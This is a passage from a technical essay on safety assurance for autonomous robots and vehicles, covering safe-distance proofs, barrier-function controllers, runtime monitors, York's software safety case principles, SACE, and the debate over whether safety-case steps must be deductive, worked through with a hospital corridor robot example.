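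*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₀²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time, *b*₁ the least it will then brake, and *b*₂ the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 4 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s². These values are only illustrative.

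- While responding, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.
- The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than this. The rear car must then give the "proper response", which is to keep its acceleration within *a* for the response time and afterwards brake at *b*₁ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

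Induction over time proves that the rear car never hits the front one. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe. Before any crash, the gap must become dangerous, and at that moment it still equals the safe distance. By definition, this distance is enough for the proper response to avoid a crash, however the front car brakes within its limit. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and a stationary car may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous again.

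If all drivers follow the rules and the assumed limits hold, nobody crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia". They prove it for a single lane, then extend the definitions to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

A car can also deal with each neighbour separately. Each neighbour sets a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car keeps to the lowest limit. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up. If the rules also required a car to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at once.

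A higher *b*₂ allows for harder braking by the front car but lengthens the safe distance. If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops 5 m sooner than the rear car allowed for, and the proof no longer holds. Assuming unlimited braking would remove that risk but raise the safe distance to 65.4 m, as if the front car were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally at that distance. They want regulators to set the values, since these define what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

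Robots need less distance between them when each can rely on the other to brake. If two corridor robots meet head-on, each travelling at 1.5 m/s, each needs 0.86 m to stop, so a gap of 1.73 m is enough if both brake. A robot that has to assume the other will keep coming needs 2.29 m.

The original RSS proof was written for people to read. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that nobody had expressed the rules in formal logic, so nobody could formally derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then used KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor, to prove that cars obeying the rules for motion along the road do not collide. It also turned the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, and used monitors to measure how well a simulation agreed with the model.

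### When safety blocks progress

None of these proofs requires the robot to reach its goal. Mitsch and colleagues call safety and liveness "diametrically opposed", because liveness requires motion, which may be unsafe. Ames and colleagues combine a Lyapunov function, which drives the robot towards its goal, with a barrier function, which keeps it safe. If the two conflict, their optimisation may relax the Lyapunov condition but never the barrier condition.

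Mitsch and colleagues prove that if nothing is in its way, a robot can stop inside a target zone by approaching slowly enough, and a suitable controller always makes it do so by a deadline. To stop within a 20 cm zone at its charger, the corridor robot must approach at about 0.57 m/s or less. At 0.5 m/s, and with an acceleration of 1 m/s², it is guaranteed to arrive from 10 m away within about 21 seconds.

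A guarantee that the robot will reach its destination depends on how other people behave. Someone who keeps stepping in front of the robot can hold it up forever, and no safe controller can prevent this. Mitsch and colleagues therefore assume, for a robot that has to cross an intersection, that the other vehicle always moves at some minimum speed and so cannot park in the middle. A hospital could make a similar assumption about trolleys, but it would have to ensure that they keep moving.

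Even a stationary obstacle can trap the robot. Suppose the planner steers straight for the charger, and a bed stands in the way with its long side facing the robot. The filter removes only the part of the command that points into the bed, so the robot slides along the side until the charger is directly across the bed from it. There the whole command points into the bed, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stays put. Robots that start a little to the left or right slide to the same point. At a round pillar, the remaining motion carries the robot away from the line that runs through the charger and the pillar's centre, so only a robot exactly on that line gets stuck.

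Control engineers call such resting places undesired equilibria. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) cites two papers about them. According to the title of one, these equilibria can be asymptotically stable, and the one beside the bed is.

A better planner can avoid the trap beside the bed, but any continuous rule still leaves some starting point from which the robot never arrives, as in the earlier choice between passing left and right. A ring of robots around the bed shows why. Neighbouring robots stay close together, so the ring can stretch but not break. For every robot to reach the charger, the ring would have to shrink to a point without crossing the bed, which is as impossible as shrinking a rubber band to a point while it is around a post.

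This argument applies only if the robot can pass the obstacle on either side. If the bed is against a wall, no ring of robots can surround it, and a continuous rule may be able to bring them all to the charger.

The method that Braun and Kellett criticised on this point merged the Lyapunov and barrier functions into one. *Stabilization with guaranteed safety using control Lyapunov-barrier function* presented the method in *Automatica*, which later published their comment on it.

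Designers can accept a few starting points from which the robot gets stuck, which may do little harm if the slightest nudge frees it. Or they can let the controller switch abruptly between passing on the left and on the right. Sensor noise might then make a robot near the dividing line switch sides repeatedly, so it also needs a memory to keep to its chosen side until it is past the bed. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) uses hybrid controllers to try to both avoid obstacles and reach the goal.

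### Checking a learned controller

Designers can also use a barrier condition to certify a controller that was learned rather than derived. Suppose a neural network has learned to choose the corridor robot's acceleration from the gap and the speed. To certify the network, the designers must show that the acceleration it chooses satisfies the filter's inequality at every safe state.

The proof divides the range of gaps and speeds into small cells. If each cell spans 10 cm and 0.1 m/s, gaps up to 4 m and speeds up to 1.5 m/s make 600 cells. In the cell with gaps from 2.5 to 2.6 m and speeds from 1.4 to 1.5 m/s, the robot must brake hardest at the smallest gap and highest speed, where it needs at least 1.05 m/s². A program then calculates the weakest braking that the network could command anywhere in the cell. If that is 1.2 m/s², the cell passes, which proves that the network commands enough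 braking in every state in the cell.

If a cell fails, the program can split it and try again, since the calculated limits may have been too loose. If the program finds a state where the network actually brakes too little, the designers can add that state to the training data and retrain the network.

Researchers also train neural networks as certificates and then verify them. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) cites work on formally verified neural Lyapunov functions and on learning and verifying functions that cover both stability and safety.

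The test is practical here because the network has two inputs and a formula gives the correct answer. Neither is true of a network that works directly from camera images, so the certificate relies on other evidence for the size of the gap.

### A simple controller that takes over

When a controller is too complicated to verify, designers can surround it with parts simple enough to verify. Engineers proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system runs. A complex controller normally drives, while a simple, verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches to the simple one when necessary. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. A barrier filter is a gentler version that changes a command only as much as safety requires.

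The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. For the corridor robot, the simple controller just brakes, so the acceleration test from the verified model can serve as the switching rule. If the monitor and brakes together need up to 0.2 seconds to respond and the planner can accelerate at 1 m/s², the monitor must switch when a person is 2.72 m away. If they need only 0.05 seconds, 2.00 m is enough, so faster safety hardware would let the robot work 72 cm closer to people without changing the planner.

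Mitsch and colleagues generate the monitor from the proof, using a method called ModelPlex. At each cycle, the monitor checks that the model allows the planner's decision and could have produced the latest measurements. If the planner accelerates when the gap is too small, or a person moves faster than the assumed limit, the check fails and the robot stops. The theorem guarantees that the robot stops in time after a planner error, but not when a person exceeds the speed limit, because the theorem assumes that limit holds. Stopping is then only the best remaining option.

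Factories already use a simpler version of this arrangement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot arms with a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

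For the corridor robot, a speed limit that rises in a straight line from zero at 0.32 m to 1.5 m/s at 2.38 m would stay within the safe speeds. The top speed given by the formula rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a straight line between two points on its curve lies below the curve. Halfway along, at 1.35 m, the straight line allows 0.75 m/s and the formula allows 0.85 m/s.

The same paper proposes tracking where operators stand, adjusting the fields accordingly, and comparing the old and new layouts for cost, cycle time and use of space. The layout is then based on data, but a rule still links the speed to the safety distance.

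Such a monitor must check more than speed and distance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with machine learning, divide it into an environment guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. On the corridor robot, these might check that the floor is dry, that the scanner is working and that the commanded speed is within the limit. The template also requires a justification that the guards are sufficient together, because a hazard that none of them checks for would go undetected.

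## How do principles and proofs fit into a whole safety case?

A proof that the corridor robot stops in time supports only one claim in its safety case. The hospital also needs reasons to believe that the engineers thought of the right hazards, that the real brakes are as good as the ones in the proof, and that the robot runs the program they analysed. Several groups have published principles for building such a case, but unlike the principles Harper and Winfield had in mind, most of these can't be used to deduce a robot's behaviour.

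### Principles about the robot and principles about the argument

A design principle, such as the stopping principle, is about the robot. An engineer can use the stopping principle to calculate a speed limit from figures for braking and walking speed.

An argument principle is about the safety case. For example, the case must contain a safety requirement for every hazard. A reviewer who applies this principle may notice if the engineers forgot about people stepping out of doorways, but can't use it to work out how fast the robot should pass a doorway.

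### The 4+1 principles

The best-known argument principles for software come from the University of York. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, drew them from standards and industry practice and regard them as the core of any software safety justification:

- **Principle 1:** Define software safety requirements that address the ways the software could contribute to hazards.
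- **Principle 2:** Maintain the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
- **Principle 3:** Satisfy the requirements.
- **Principle 4:** Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- **Principle 4+1:** Make the confidence in all of this match the software's contribution to the risk.

The last has its odd number because it applies to the other four.

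Under Principle 1, software requirements must address specific failures. A requirement that the software be correct is too vague. The corridor robot could hit a person if its software commands too high a speed, sends the brake command late or never sends it, and each of these failures needs its own requirement.

Principle 2 is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the robot must react within 0.2 seconds, and the designers divide this into 0.08 seconds for the scanner, 0.07 for the program and 0.05 for the brakes. If the scanner's supplier treats 0.08 seconds as an average rather than a maximum, the robot will sometimes react late, and when a person is approaching, the distance between them shrinks by 31 cm with every extra tenth of a second. Each limit would still trace back to the original requirement on paper. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly add that engineers can't avoid the problem by putting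 every detail into the top-level requirement, because some details depend on later design decisions.

Principle 4 is needed because software can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous. Suppose the designers save battery power by switching the scanner off whenever the robot is stationary. If the motors start before the first new scan arrives, the robot briefly moves without current scan data. No requirement covered this hazard because it didn't exist until the designers decided to switch the scanner off.

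The York researchers turn the principles into an argument pattern, a reusable outline in GSN. It starts with one goal for each way the software could contribute to a hazard. For the late brake command, part of it might look like this:

- Goal: The software does not make the robot brake late.
  - Goal: The separate time limits preserve the intent of the 0.2-second limit. Solution: Review of the limits, all defined as maximums. (Principle 2)
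  - Goal: The program sends the brake command within 0.07 seconds of a scan. Solution: Worst-case timing analysis. (Principle 3)
  - Goal: No design decision at this level delays braking in some other way. Solution: Failure analysis. (Principle 4)

The same group of goals then repeats for each more detailed level of the design. A separate confidence argument covers Principle 4+1 by giving the reasons to trust the evidence and describing what remains uncertain.

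The researchers had already used the pattern for an aircraft's wheel brakes. The pattern is general because it contains nothing about how any machine should behave. Deductive design can make individual goals easier to support, for example when the three time limits add up to 0.2 seconds.

### Principles for robots in nuclear plants

The RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, published a set of principles that mixes the two kinds. Three of its six authors worked for the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, make seven main recommendations:

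1. Assure both the hardware and the software.
2. Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment.
3. Combine formal methods, simulation and physical tests, and use the strongest methods on the components that matter most.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
5. Define the robot's tasks and missions clearly.
6. Check the system while it runs as well as beforehand.
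7. Trace requirements through the design and into the deployed system.

These imply little about a robot's movements, but the detailed principles behind them are more useful. One is that software can create a "logical barrier", a line the robot must not cross, in front of a physical one. The paper suggests validating the line's position from the robot's reaction and braking time at top speed. For the corridor robot at 1.5 m/s, this puts the line at least 0.86 m in front of a closed fire door.

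Another principle is that a "governor" that engineers can analyse more easily should check an unpredictable component's output before it reaches the motors. This rules out connecting a learned planner straight to the wheels. Luckcuck and colleagues share Harper's caution about learning. They would use opaque statistical methods only where necessary, and avoid learning in service unless absolutely necessary.

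One of their principles implies that people should come near the robot only after its makers have demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures. A robot heavy enough to hurt someone could do so if its brakes failed on a slope, so it could never share a corridor with patients. This requirement may be workable in a nuclear facility, where walls can separate the robot from its operators, but in a hospital it would permit only robots too light and slow to injure anyone.

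### What follows from "careful and competent"?

Britain is preparing safety principles for self-driving vehicles, and these principles will have legal force. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft in June. The draft's standard is a careful and competent human driver, which the department considers higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk.

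The draft contains ten principles, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS, which expects the Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). It lists the draft's main areas as obeying traffic rules, controlling the vehicle, anticipating and responding to hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, notes in its own *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that cyber resilience and explainability have no principles of their own.

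Nobody can calculate a following distance from "careful and competent" alone. Most people the department consulted described such driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact standard, that of a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. An examiner could test a car against this standard, but it still wouldn't give designers values to use in their equations.

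The principle of obeying traffic rules is more useful to a designer. Many respondents took it to include the Highway Code, under which drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. This is the same as the stopping principle, so a designer can derive a speed limit from it. A principle about staying within defined limits also implies that the car must recognise a limit before crossing it.

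The department's argument includes a large inductive step. The department considers that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will be safer. But it also expects automated vehicles to differ from people and possibly introduce different risks. For example, a car could pass an examiner's test on every listed behaviour and still swerve at a shadow, a fault that examiners wouldn't think to look for in a human.

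### Eight stages for an autonomous system

York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers whole autonomous systems in eight stages, each with its own argument pattern for the safety case. The July 2026 update mainly revised the verification stage.

1. **Operating context.** The engineers describe what the robot does by itself, its operating domain and the scenarios it will meet there, then argue that the description is complete and detailed enough. "Wall" may be too vague, because a laser scanner can miss a translucent wall.
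2. **Hazardous scenarios.** At each decision the robot makes, the engineers compare what is really there with what the robot believes, and work out the result of every option. If an object is in the way and the robot doesn't know it, carrying on leads to a collision. Stopping can also be hazardous, because the robot may block the way.
3. **Safe operating concept.** The engineers state how the whole robot must behave to deal with those scenarios. They may also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault. If the corridor robot's long-range sensor fails and it can see only 1 m, it could continue at up to 0.59 m/s.
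4. **Safety requirements.** They divide the required behaviour among the parts, level by level, and argue that each level preserves the intent of the one above.
5. **Design.** They justify the main design decisions, including any backup components and monitors. Two identical scanners add little protection against a limitation they share.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for dangerous things the design could do despite meeting its requirements. After each change to the design they look again, since the change may have introduced new failures.
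7. **Operation outside the domain.** They argue that the robot recognises when it is leaving its operating domain and has a plan for reducing the risk there.
8. **Verification.** They provide evidence from tests, formal proofs or both that the robot meets its requirements.

The robot's encounter with the porter who pulls a bed backwards through the ward doors belongs in the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues call this a "non-mission interaction" because it has nothing to do with the robot's task, and they cite later work by Harper and Praminda Caleb-Solly on finding such interactions.

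The seventh stage is easy to underestimate because a person may take a long time to gain control. Hawkins and colleagues report that human drivers have needed around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. The corridor robot would travel more than 50 m in that time, so it should stop first and then call for help.

Proof has a formal place only in the eighth stage, where the argument pattern requires other claims alongside it. The engineers must show that the property they proved captures the intent of the safety requirement, that the model represents the robot and its surroundings well enough, and that they did the analysis in a trustworthy way. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods with caution and alongside testing, because these claims are hard to support in a complex setting. That seems right for a proof about a whole robot among people,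 but too cautious for a small calculation such as the sum of three time limits. Deduction is also useful in earlier stages, when engineers work out the speed limit for a reduced operating domain.

SACE assumes that somebody else has already made the hardest value judgement, which is defining "sufficiently safe". It also stops at deployment and leaves the details of machine-learning components to a companion guide called AMLAS.

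### What the standards require

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with standards that set high-level objectives but don't prescribe how to show that a system meets them. A maker may therefore use a deductive argument, but has to defend it.

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, is more prescriptive. The 2025 edition made its separation formulas binding, so a maker who relies on separation has to show that the robot satisfies them. The maker doesn't have to justify the formulas, and so accepts their assumptions, including how fast people walk. The corridor robot isn't an industrial robot, so its maker could borrow the formulas but would need to justify using them among patients.

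The Department for Transport reports that a proposed United Nations regulation for self-driving cars would require a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. If adopted, it should come into force in early 2027.

### A safety case for the corridor robot

The fragment below covers one hazard, the moving robot touching a person. Its stopping rule requires the robot to drive slowly enough to stop before reaching the nearest person, or the nearest place where a person could be hidden, even if that person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s.

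| Claim | Support | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim.** In the ward corridors, the robot never touches a person while it is moving. | Claims 1 to 6 | Deductive |
| **1. Hazards are identified.** The hazard list includes every situation in which the moving robot could touch a person. | Hazard analysis, observation of the wards, independent review | Evidence |
| **2. The stopping rule covers them.** Every situation on the list is a case of the one in the model. | Comparison of each situation with the model | Deductive if the list is precise, otherwise judgement |
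| **3. The rule works in the model.** A modelled robot that obeys the rule never touches a person while moving. | Machine-checked proof | Deductive |
| **4. The model matches the robot.** The real robot brakes, accelerates and reacts within the model's limits. | Brake tests and timing measurements | Evidence |
| **5. The code matches the model.** The program commands only movements that the rule allows. | Proof about the code, or tests | Deductive if proved, evidence if tested |
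| **6. The premises hold in the corridor.** People walk no faster than 1.6 m/s, the floor is dry, and the robot detects everyone in view. | Survey of walking speeds, cleaning procedures, detection trials | Evidence |

To see why the top step is deductive, suppose the moving robot did touch someone. If claims 1 and 2 are true, the situation was on the list and the model covers it. If claims 4, 5 and 6 are also true, the robot and the person both behaved as the model allows. But claim 3 is that the robot touches no one under those conditions. At least one of the six claims must therefore be false, and investigators would know to check those six.

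Working through claim 2 can change the design. For example, an earlier version of the rule might have covered only people the robot can see. That rule would fail if a nurse stepped out of a doorway 1 m ahead, because a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs 2.38 m to stop safely. If the rule also covers places where a person could be hidden, the robot slows to 0.59 m/s before it reaches the doorway.

The designers can also make claim 4 easier to support by choosing a more cautious model. Suppose the brakes usually deliver 2 m/s² but a few tests come close to falling short. If the designers put 1.5 m/s² in the model instead, the tests support the claim by a wider margin, but the stopping distance grows by 59 cm to 2.97 m. The designers can make the same trade-off with walking speed and reaction time.

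Bloomfield and colleagues keep such steps separate by building arguments from five kinds of block: dividing a claim into parts, substituting one object for an equivalent one, making a vague claim precise, calculating or proving a value, and adding evidence. Each block can have a side claim that justifies the step. For the corridor robot, the proof is a calculation block, and the move from the model to the real robot is a substitution block with claims 4 and 5 as its side claims. A case that showed only the proof would omit these claims, and readmight not notice that the case depended on them.

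The fragment is still far from a whole case. It doesn't cover a patient who trips over the stationary robot, or a robot that stops in front of a fire exit. It also lacks a plan for a corridor where somebody has just spilled water; such planning belongs to SACE's seventh stage. There is a separate dispute about whether evidence steps such as claims 1, 4 and 6 could be made deductive.

### A robot that inspects nuclear stores

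*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) goes further in connecting proofs to a written argument. It models a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. A "safety wrapper" between the navigation software and the motors has three modes. In patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. Above one radiation threshold, the wrapper switches to caution mode and slows the robot down. Above a higher threshold, it stops the robot until somebody retrieves it. The wrapper ignores the operator's commands in both restricted modes. The scenario is illustrative, and the results are about models.

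The researchers drew the controllers in RoboChart, a language for diagrams of robot software, and checked them with FDR4, a program that explores every state a model can reach. They wrote checks for eight requirements, including that the robot visits the points in order, ends the mission if its battery runs low and never leaves the emergency mode by itself. They show results for two of the eight, which require that the wrapper always responds the same way to the same events and never gets stuck. Both checks passed across 209 states, with 415 transitions without time and 624 with time included.

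Another check was that after a green, amber or red radiation reading, the wrapper's next action is to command a speed of 2, 1 or 0 respectively. This check detects only forbidden sequences of events, so a wrapper that froze after a red reading would pass it. A separate check that the wrapper never gets stuck rules out such freezing, but neither check sets a deadline for the command.

PRISM, the other tool, calculates probabilities. Its model includes chance events, such as a rise in radiation or a wrong turn into a forbidden zone. Of the 17 properties the researchers defined, 11 are quantities to calculate, such as the probability that the mission succeeds or the expected number of high-radiation exposures. The other six are pass-or-fail rules, for example that the robot is always stationary in emergency mode. The calculated numbers depend on estimates that somebody has to supply, including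 the chance of a wrong turn. Somebody also has to decide what probability is acceptable before anyone can use the numbers to show that the robot is safe enough.

Two of the pass-or-fail formulas do not match their descriptions. One is supposed to guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode. The printed formula, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)], means that with probability 1, the radiation will at some point be critical while the robot is in emergency mode. A robot could satisfy this by responding to the tenth critical reading after ignoring nine, and would violate it on a mission that never met critical radiation, even if it did nothing wrong. The formula for caution mode has the same fault. This is the loss of intent that York's Principle 2 is meant to prevent, and PRISM can't detect it because it checks only the formula it receives.

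The study also illustrates Principle 4. Stopping in emergency mode leaves the robot where it measured the dangerous radiation, and somebody may have to go in and fetch it. But elsewhere in the paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues say this mode triggers "immediate withdrawal". Whoever writes the safety case would have to establish which of the two the robot does and argue that it is the safer choice.

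### Keeping the argument up to date

Engineers change their models often, and an argument that cites old results can mislead. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a plugin, PRISM2GSN, to deal with this. When an engineer saves the file of properties, the plugin does the following:

1. It finds the matching PRISM model and runs the analysis.
2. It extracts the verdicts, probabilities and expected values from PRISM's output.
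3. It writes a new argument in GSN, with a top goal that the system satisfies the properties and a subgoal for each one.
4. It attaches the formula to each subgoal as context and PRISM's result as the solution.

This removes copying errors and saves tedious work, but the automation is partial. The plugin reacts to changes in the property file, so an engineer who changes only the model has to save the properties again, or the argument will still contain the old results. The researchers link the RoboChart results by hand and, after each argument is generated, manually add notes, for example to mark a claim that needs checking in service. These notes have to be kept or replaced the next time the plugin runs.

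The generated argument covers the equivalent of claim 3 in the corridor robot's case. It contains no claim that the properties cover the hazards or that the model matches a real robot, so an engineer could save a badly chosen property and get a well-structured, up-to-date argument for it within moments.

In *Evolution of Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (2019), Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi treat development as a series of increasingly detailed models and use Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When engineers add detail, they prove that the simpler model's guarantees still hold, so they can keep the earlier proof instead of repeating the whole analysis.

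For the corridor robot, the simpler model might have brakes that respond at once, and the next might add the 0.2-second delay. The old guarantee would not hold for the new model until the designers lengthened the stopping distance, and they would discover this when the proof failed. PRISM2GSN would run the new analysis and report the result, so the engineer would need much less skill. Isabelle takes more work but also checks the reasoning between claims, whereas PRISM2GSN gives every argument the same structure whether or not the argument's properties are enough for safety. Neither tool can check the brake tests or the survey of the ward.

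## Must every step of a safety case be deductive?

Everyone agrees that the steps from evidence to claims in the corridor robot's safety case are inductive. People disagree about whether the steps above them, where subclaims combine to support a larger claim, must be deductive. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that all of these higher steps should be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge in *Assurance 2.0* that in current practice they often aren't.

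### Repairing a weak step

Rushby distinguishes evidential steps, which lead from evidence to a claim, from reasoning steps, which lead from subclaims to a larger claim. Reviewers weigh the evidence, and if it is strong enough they treat the claim as settled. For a reasoning step, they check whether the subclaims entail the larger claim, which is not a matter of degree. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety firm Adelard, developed this idea into a method called Assurance 2.0.

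Suppose the corridor robot's case contains this step:

- Subclaim: The engineers carried out a thorough hazard analysis.
- Subclaim: The robot deals safely with every hazard on the resulting list.
- Claim: The robot deals safely with every hazard.

Both subclaims could be true and the claim still false if a thorough analysis missed a hazard, such as a porter pulling a bed backwards through the ward doors. To repair the step, the engineers replace the first subclaim with "The list contains every hazard, alone and in combination with others." The two subclaims now entail the claim, and the hazard analysis becomes evidence for the new subclaim. The new subclaim needs to cover combinations because a robot might cope with a wet floor or an approaching nurse alone, but not with both at once.

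Assurance 2.0 calls this kind of condition a side claim. If the engineers can't yet say what a step lacks, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder.

Before the repair, a reviewer had to decide whether "thorough" was good enough for "every", and there is no agreed way to decide that. Rushby adds that authors faced with such a step tend to pile on extra evidence just in case. After the repair, the reviewer can ask whether the evidence would look any different if the list were incomplete. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence *e* is if the claim *c* is true with how likely it is if *c* is false:

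(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tidy report following an accepted method is 95% likely if the list is complete and 90% likely if it isn't. The report scores only 0.03. Now suppose a separate team watches the wards for a month and sees nothing that isn't on the list. If this result is 95% likely with a complete list and 30% likely with an incomplete one, it scores 0.52. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, but the question is still how much more likely the evidence is if the list is complete than if it isn't.

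### Has the doubt only moved?

Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher now at NASA, objects to this kind of repair. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he discusses almost the same example and says the new premise would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". He is right, because any reason people had to doubt that the robot handles every hazard is now a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

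The reply is that relocation is useful because reviewers then know where to look. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) goes further and says that a step whose subclaims merely "strongly suggest" its claim is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

Adding the missing premise is a good answer when people can check it, such as whether the brake tests used the same tyres as the finished robot. It is a weaker answer when the premise is that nobody has forgotten anything, because few engineers would believe that a list of hospital hazards is complete. The original step at least had believable premises. The repaired step is valid but relies on a premise that is probably false, and a valid argument from a false premise gives no support to its conclusion.

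A better repair for this step also weakens the claim. The engineers could claim only that hazards missing from the list injure someone less than once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/*p* rule, 300,000 hours of supervised running without such an injury would support this with 95% confidence, if conditions in the trial matched those in service. Twenty robots running day and night would reach that total in 625 days. Some doubt would remain, but the hospital would know how much testing it would take to reduce it.

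Rushby and Bloomfield have themselves allowed exceptions. In 2020 they wanted steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, still prefer deductive steps but accept that these are not always feasible. They let an assessor reduce confidence in a claim to reflect doubt about the inference itself, in one example by a factor of 0.95, which a deductive step would not need. Rushby had called the original proposal "radical" in 2015 and left open whether it would work in practice, and it seems not to work when applied strictly.

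### Toulmin's alternative

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out a different model of argument that influenced some pioneers of assurance cases. In Toulmin's model, a *warrant* justifies the move from facts to a claim, usually with a qualification and a list of exceptions. For the corridor robot, such an argument might be: "The robot detected all 500 people in the trial, so *presumably* it will detect the next one, since the trial resembled the ward, *unless* that person is lying under a blanket."

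Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. In logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. The deductivists call their approach "natural language deductivism", a term that, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, a critic coined as a pejorative.

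The two models treat known exceptions similarly. Toulmin would list the blanket after "unless", and Rushby would add a subclaim that nobody is lying under one. They differ over exceptions nobody has thought of. Toulmin's "presumably" leaves room for those, whereas Rushby's deductive step needs a premise that there are none. Toulmin's version more accurately describes what the engineers believe, but Rushby's gives a reviewer more to challenge, which probably matters more in a safety case.

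### Who can read it?

Graydon also criticises formal safety arguments in general. Managers, operators and maintenance engineers all use safety cases, and few of them read symbolic logic. Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety arguments and selected 20 papers. Few made explicit claims about the benefits of formalisation, and none had substantial evidence for them.

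One formula that Graydon quotes, from work by Brunel and Cazin, illustrates the danger. It is meant to state that an aircraft's detect-and-avoid function is correct. With *d* for the distance to an obstacle and *m* for the minimum safe distance, it is equivalent to

always (*d* < *m*) → ((*d* ≠ 0) until (*d* > *m*)).

By the usual rules for reading such formulas, "always" covers only the first bracket. The requirement therefore applies only if the obstacle is too close the whole time, so an aircraft that starts at a safe distance satisfies it even if it then crashes. "Always" was presumably meant to cover the whole formula. Many certifiers would miss this mistake, but they would be much less likely to miss it in English.

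This is a problem with symbols more than with deduction. Graydon distinguishes the two, and points out that "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" is deductive in plain English. Assurance 2.0 also keeps its claims in ordinary language. Engineers do any complicated proof separately and cite the result as evidence, so checking the logic of the argument itself mostly means confirming that every claim has support, which software can do.

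But Graydon's point about missing evidence also applies to Assurance 2.0. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that they had applied its ideas in research projects and had "some success" using them to train engineers and managers. They reported no comparison with ordinary safety cases.

### What a proof adds to confidence

Suppose an argument has ten independent premises, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, even if the deduction is valid. If the premises are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 90% to 99%. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as likely to be true as all its premises together, since it may be true even when a premise is false. For example, a robot with slightly weaker brakes than its makers claim might still never hit anyone.

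If the engineers are 90% sure by judgement alone that the corridor robot's stopping rule works in the model, and 99% sure of each of the other five claims in its case, the chance that all six are true is 86%. A proof of the rule raises it to 95%. But if they are only 80% sure that the hazard list is complete, the same proof raises the figure from 69% to 77%, and further work on the proof will not raise it.

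Doubt about the argument can easily outweigh the risk that the argument calculates. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong),

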